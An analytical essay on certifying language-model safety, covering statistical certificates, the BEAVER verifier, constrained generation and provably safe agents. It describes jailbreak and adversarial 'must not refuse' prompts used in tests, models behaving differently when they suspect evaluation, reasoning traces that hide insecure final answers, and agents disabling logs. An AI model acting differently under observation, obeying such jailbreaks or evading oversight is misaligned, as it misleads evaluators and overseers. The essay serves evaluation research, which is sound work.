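The choice of distribution can change the result a great deal. In Wang and colleagues' cybercrime tests, the median bounds on Claude Sonnet 4's failure rate were 2.8% and 20.5% when the questions were random and some included a jailbreak. They were 19.5% and 46.7% when the questions followed a path that ended close to the harmful goal. Both results can be correct because they concern different conversations. In *Keeping chatbots free of biases*, Adams (2024) quotes Singh as saying that the bias bounds apply "in unseen scenarios", which is true provided that those scenarios come from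 the chosen distribution.

The interval's accuracy also depends on the oracle's decisions being correct. When Chaudhary and colleagues compared their oracle for gender bias with human raters, it matched them in 76% of cases. Suppose a model shows bias in 10% of its response pairs, and an oracle misses half of these but raises no false alarms. More samples will then narrow the interval around 5% instead of the true 10%.

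Harmless rewording of a prompt often changes a model's answer, so different responses for a man and a woman don't prove that gender caused the difference. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore uses harmless paraphrases as a baseline. The near-perfect scores without added text suggest that the group's oracle rarely flags ordinary variation as bias. But jailbreaks may make a model's answers more erratic in general, and the bias study's comparisons with prompts without added text and with a fixed jailbreak can't separate that effect from bias.

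The most important limitation for security is that a certificate bounds an average. Chaudhary and colleagues state that their specifications concern average-case behaviour, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Certifying a failure rate of at most 0.01% takes about 37,000 samples without a failure. If the true rate is 0.01%, someone who draws 10,000 prompts from the same distribution still has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, and a skilled attacker wouldn't draw them at random. The certificate is more useful for estimating how often ordinary use will go wrong, but only if the distribution resembles ordinary use, and the group's distributions mostly consist of deliberate provocations.

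### Comparison with a benchmark score

Ordinary benchmarks can also have confidence intervals. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) also compares responses to paired questions about different groups, and reports a bias rate of 26% with a 95% interval of 20% to 31%. Its human graders differed significantly in how much bias they found, so deciding what counts as bias is still a problem when people replace the automatic oracle.

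The formal specification defines precisely what the interval covers, whereas with a fixed set of questions, readers have to guess which other questions the result applies to. Another team can use a Lumos program to draw new prompts from the same distribution and check the result. Drawing new prompts also makes it harder for a model to score well just because its training data included the test questions, a weakness of benchmarks that Chaudhary and colleagues point out.

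In the abstract that Lummis circulated, Singh promises "stronger generalization guarantees than standard evaluation approaches". This is fair if "standard" means a score on a fixed list, but the group still builds its distributions around such lists. The bias certificates cover variations in the text placed before 298 fixed prompt pairs, so they are local, like a proof about rotations of one photograph. They don't cover prompts outside the dataset, such as an engineer's job application or a new question about a nurse.

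Wang and colleagues roughly measured how much the sampling adds by comparing their certificates with two fixed tests, one of separate questions and one of prearranged five-question conversations. Across all six models, the certificate's lower bound exceeded the failure rate on separate questions by more than five percentage points in 1,078 of 1,632 cases (66%), but exceeded the rate in prearranged conversations by that margin in only 173 (11%). Lower bounds are conservative, so these counts probably understate the benefit of sampling. Still, much of the improvement over single questions seems to come from using conversations, which an ordinary benchmark can also do.

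### Models that suspect a test

Neither benchmarks nor certificates account for the possibility that a model behaves differently on prompts that look like tests. Prompts that begin with random tokens or a well-known jailbreak are probably easy to recognise as artificial. A larger sample doesn't solve this, because 37,000 such prompts would give a very precise estimate of the model's behaviour only on prompts of that kind. The certificate still holds for the distribution it covers, but it may be a poor guide to what the model does for real users.

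It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. The pseudonymous author cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, an analysis of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

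If models are more careful when they suspect they are being tested, high certified failure rates such as DeepSeek-R1's are still strong evidence of danger, and the true rates may be even higher. But a low certified rate would be much weaker evidence of safety. Testers could reduce the problem by sampling from real conversations, but companies have good privacy reasons not to release the records this requires.

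## Bounds on a model's outputs, and guarantees in deployed systems

The group's statistical certificates usually judge one response to each sampled prompt, but most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one the next time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which Singh co-wrote, presents a verifier that works directly on the probabilities of those word choices. For a single prompt, it computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's response passes an oracle.

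### How BEAVER searches the possible responses

In one forward pass, a language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER would ideally add up the probabilities of all responses that pass the oracle, but the number of responses grows exponentially with their length.

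BEAVER keeps running totals of the probability of responses that have passed, failed or not yet been resolved. Suppose these are 0.60 passed, 0.25 failed and 0.15 unresolved. The model would pass with probability 0.60 if all the unresolved responses failed and 0.75 if they all passed, so the bounds are [0.60, 0.75]. If the model has to pass with probability 0.8 on this prompt, BEAVER can already certify the prompt as risky. If the requirement were 0.7, it would have to keep searching.

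At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable open item. If it is an unfinished response, BEAVER uses one forward pass to extend it with each possible next token. If it is a finished response, the oracle checks it, which needs no forward pass.

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes computer commands. A user asks for a list of all files in a folder, including hidden ones. The oracle rejects any response that contains *rm* (which deletes files), *chmod* (which changes who may use them) or the location of the password file. The first forward pass gives *ls* a probability of 0.60, *echo* 0.15, *rm* 0.12 and *chmod* 0.05, with the rest going to two other options. After eight forward passes the bounds are 0.58 and 0.91, so they don't yet settle whether the model meets a requirement of 0.9.

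But nothing the model writes after *rm* can make the response acceptable to this oracle. If BEAVER counts *rm* and *chmod* as failures as soon as they appear, the upper bound falls to 0.83, and five forward passes are enough to certify the prompt as risky.

The paper proves that no verifier of this type can resolve every text above a chosen probability (the tolerance) in fewer forward passes than BEAVER. Adding a token never makes a text more probable, so every such verifier has to expand the same likely beginnings, and BEAVER expands only those. At any given length, fewer than 1,000 texts can have a probability above 0.001, so at that tolerance BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000 forward passes for responses of up to 32 tokens.

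A modern model's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, too many to store at every step. The practical version keeps at most 500 of them and adds the probability of the rest to the upper bound, as if they had all passed. This loosens the bounds but keeps them sound.

### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. In the privacy task, the model is given five people's names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the bankrupt company's emails, and must supply a sixth person's address. In the code task, it continues a program from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. In the toxicity task, it completes sentences chosen to provoke offensive language. The researchers combined each request with adversarial instructions, such as telling the model that it is a data recovery tool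 and must not refuse, and sampled 300 prompts per task.

A prompt counts as risky if the model's responses to it fail the oracle more than 10% of the time. The table gives lower bounds, at 95% confidence, on the share of risky prompts in each distribution.

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 29.0% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6% | 33.4% | 90.3% |
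| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 34.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5% | 45.9% | 89.5% |

The paper's introduction states that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts are risky for all models on all tasks. This minimum holds only for privacy. The lowest figures are 27% for code and 14% for toxicity.

The privacy figures also need careful interpretation, because the oracle counts a response as a leak if it contains any of 3,294 Enron addresses. Some of these addresses are at company domains, where a model could work out someone's address from their name and the usual pattern. A correct guess is still a privacy problem, but it doesn't show that the model memorised the address.

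The paper compares BEAVER with a sampling verifier. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky across the five models, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code, it certified only 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but sampling took 13 times as many forward passes.

This sampling verifier, like BEAVER, must produce bounds that are certain, unlike the statistical method the group uses elsewhere. It therefore adds up the probabilities of the distinct responses it draws, and a repeated response doesn't tighten the bounds. A tester who accepts 95% confidence can do much better. On the toxicity prompts, Gemma-3-12B failed at least 68% of the time on average. If four out of ten random responses to a prompt fail, the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is 12%, which is enough to call the prompt risky. Ten responses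 of 32 tokens take at most 320 forward passes, whereas BEAVER averaged 595 on this task, though it kept going after reaching a verdict. The factor of 7.6 is therefore an advantage over sampling only when the bounds must be certain.

### What the bounds leave open

Responses in these experiments were limited to 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. Verification at the 32-token limit took about two minutes. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search grows rapidly with response length, so a coding assistant that writes whole files is far beyond what the method can handle.

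Varied responses are also a problem for BEAVER, even when all the likely ones are harmless. The researchers also ran it on the answers of two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, there were 301 cases where its reasoning included a decision to refuse a toxic request, but BEAVER could certify the answer as safe in only one of them. There are many ways to word a refusal, and when each wording has a tiny probability, most of the total probability stays unresolved.

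The bounds also depend on how the model chooses its tokens. The main experiments use the model's original probabilities, while a product might always pick the most likely token. When the researchers made Qwen3-4B do this, the number of risky code prompts fell from 103 to 85, and risky toxicity prompts fell from 52 to 31. A developer can verify the product's settings, but then the certificate covers only those settings.

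Two runs with the same settings gave different verdicts on three to six prompts out of 300. The algorithm is deterministic, but the model's software returned slightly different probabilities from run to run. The effect is small, but it matters because the method's main appeal is certainty.

Like the statistical certificates, these guarantees are relative to the oracle. In the file-listing example, plain *ls* passes although it doesn't show hidden files. The code oracle looks for known insecure patterns, so it can miss a new kind of flaw. Wadhwa and colleagues reply that benchmarks and red teaming rely on the same oracles, which is a fair comparison but doesn't make the oracles more accurate.

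### Sampling or computing?

Papers that Singh co-authored seem to disagree about sampling. In the paper on the specification language Lumos, Chaudhary and colleagues write that black-box statistical certification provides "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments". Wadhwa and colleagues criticise sampling because it rarely finds low-probability responses.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in access to models. BEAVER needs next-token probabilities, which outsiders can't get for many commercial models, so the Lumos claim is reasonable in their case. But a company can run BEAVER on its own models before release, and anyone can run it on an open-weight model, so they can get a stronger guarantee for each prompt.

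The criticism about rare responses is only partly right. Suppose a model gives one harmful response with a probability of 0.002. Fifty random responses have only a 10% chance of including it, whereas a full BEAVER search with a tolerance of 0.001 is certain to find it. The practical version might miss it, because it drops the least likely tokens at each step. But harm can be spread over thousands of different responses, each below the tolerance, and BEAVER leaves all of those unresolved. For Qwen3-4B, the average gap between the bounds was 0.25 on code and 0.22 on toxicity. With a gap that wide, BEAVER can't rule out a failure rate of 20%, whereas a thousand random responses without a failure would put the upper limit on that rate at about 0.4%, with 95% confidence.

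So BEAVER is good at proving that a prompt is dangerous, and sampling is often better at showing that failures are rare.

The two methods can be combined by sampling prompts and running BEAVER on each one. The table's lower bounds come from this procedure. Chaudhary and colleagues used the same combination in Lumos and found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. The 45.2% in the table is the share of prompts on which the chance of a leak exceeds 10%, so the two figures aren't comparable.

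The combination removes most of the uncertainty about how the model responds to a given prompt, but the sample can still miss an attacker's unusual prompt. The method also counts undecided prompts as not risky, so it gives a valid lower bound on the share of risky prompts but not the valid upper bound that a buyer needs to know the model is safe enough.

### Constraints on a running model

A developer who knows which outputs are unacceptable can also prevent the model from producing them. In constrained generation, a program intervenes each time the model is about to choose a token:

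1. The model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens.
2. A checker works out which tokens could still lead to an acceptable output.
3. The program sets the probabilities of all the others to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one.
4. The model chooses from what is left, and the process repeats.

In the file-listing example, banning *rm* and *chmod* removes 0.17 of the probability, so the chance of *ls* rises from 0.60 to 0.60/0.83, or about 0.72. The model can no longer begin with a banned command, whatever the prompt, which is a stronger guarantee than any measurement of how often it begins with one.

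SynCode, which Singh and four co-authors presented in 2024, uses the grammar of a formal language as the constraint. A grammar is easy to check, but it covers only form, so a grammatical program can still delete a user's files. Rules about meaning are harder to apply one token at a time. For example, a model might nearly always follow *cat*, a command that displays a file, with the location of the password file. A checker that bans the location still has to allow *cat*, because the command has harmless uses. The model then generates *cat* as often as before and has to complete it with something to which it assigns a low probability. IterGen, a later tool from the group, therefore lets the program go back and regenerate part of an output.

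Strict rules can also hinder reasoning, because a model that may write only a formula can't write out its reasoning first. CRANE (2025), also co-written by Singh, alternates between free text for the reasoning and constrained text for the parts that must be formal. Singh claims in the abstract for the June 2026 keynote that guiding generation with specifications improves reasoning and task performance "significantly". This is plausible for tasks where a computer has to read the answer, since a badly formed answer is useless even if the reasoning behind it is right.

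However, Wadhwa and colleagues point out that all such measures fail for open-weight models, because an adversary who downloads a model can remove the filters and constraints around it. They give this as a reason to verify the model itself before release. A model's documentation could then include a certified rate of risky prompts, which users could recompute.

It's a good argument against relying on filters, but the same adversary can also fine-tune the model. BEAVER's guarantee holds only for the exact weights it analysed, so it would cover the original model but not the fine-tuned one. The guarantee is more useful to an honest company that plans to run the model unchanged.

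Another way to supervise a running model is to read its reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues tested this by sampling the reasoning of two models and using BEAVER to bound the answers that followed. When the code in the reasoning passed the oracle, BEAVER still certified the final answer as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. In the cases that the researchers inspected, the code in the reasoning stopped before the insecure line, which does not imply deception, but someone who read only the reasoning would still have missed the problem.

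### Agents with proven limits

An agent's errors can have greater consequences because agents act as well as write. In the keynote abstract, Singh promises agents that "provably adhere to formally specified constraints", with privacy and misalignment as examples. The abstract for Singh's January talk adds resource consumption. Neither abstract explains how the group builds these agents or reports a success rate.

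The examples differ a lot in difficulty. A spending limit is easy to enforce, because a program can record what the agent has spent and block any purchase that would exceed the limit. The proof that the limit holds doesn't depend on how the language model works. It requires only that every purchase goes through the program and that the program has the correct price.

A privacy rule is harder to enforce. A program can stop an agent from sending a medical file to a stranger, but the agent could still reveal the diagnosis in its own words, or book an appointment with a cancer specialist where others can see it. To prevent every such disclosure, the designer has to track what each action might reveal, or forbid so much that the agent is no longer useful. Misalignment is even harder to rule out, because someone would have to define it in terms that a program can check. One could in principle prove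 that an agent never disables its own logs, but the agent could obey that rule and still pursue the wrong goal.

### The call for investment

In a May 2026 talk, *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI*, Singh argued that the group's results make formal verification "a necessary foundation" for reliable systems at scale and "demand sustained, substantial investment". The abstracts for the January and June talks use the milder phrase "principled foundation".

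The milder phrase fits the evidence better. The certificates have exposed failures that a fixed set of prompts could miss, which is a good reason to fund more of this work. To show that verification is necessary, Singh would also have to show that developers can't make systems reliable without it, and the group's experiments don't test that.

The talk was part of a seminar series on guaranteed safe AI, a more ambitious programme proposed by David Dalrymple and others. It aims to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification within a mathematical model of the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical essay, compares this approach with structural engineers' models of buildings and bridges, and notes that the programme goes far beyond them. Critics object that nobody has the models such proofs need. One example is the proposal to prove synthetic DNA safe for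 humans.

Steve Omohundro, who with the physicist Max Tegmark has argued for provably safe systems, defended the approach in a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and predicted that this ability would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. He accepted that an adversary can undermine a model's assumptions, for instance by tampering with the manufacture of a steel beam, and said that formal models must include such weaknesses.

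The first part of Omohundro's reply has held up well. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. But compiled code is an ideal subject for proof because the processor's instructions have precise meanings. Faster proving doesn't provide a model of the human body, and the modelling task grows if the model must also include every weakness an adversary might exploit.

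The critics and Omohundro were discussing other proposals. The objection about missing models mostly doesn't apply to BEAVER, because it analyses a network's output probabilities, which a computer can calculate without a theory of the physical world. The objection does apply to the Lumos driving tests, which use a simulator in place of real roads and rain, and it will apply to agents whenever a proof depends on what an action does outside the computer. The related complaint, that nobody can write down what "safe" means, affects all of Singh's certificates, because somebody has to choose the oracle.

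Some of the investment has already begun, though not all of it goes to certificates like Singh's. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis*, the British research agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine learning models to building tools for mathematical safety guarantees, because AI had advanced faster than the agency expected. Chaudhary and colleagues report that Amazon has adopted statistical certification in its own evaluations.

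Spending money on computing power alone would improve BEAVER's results slowly. When Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 for Qwen3-4B on the code task, the number of forward passes rose about fivefold, but the average gap between the bounds shrank only from 0.25 to 0.15. Even then, 99 of the 300 prompts were undecided, and the responses were only 32 tokens long.
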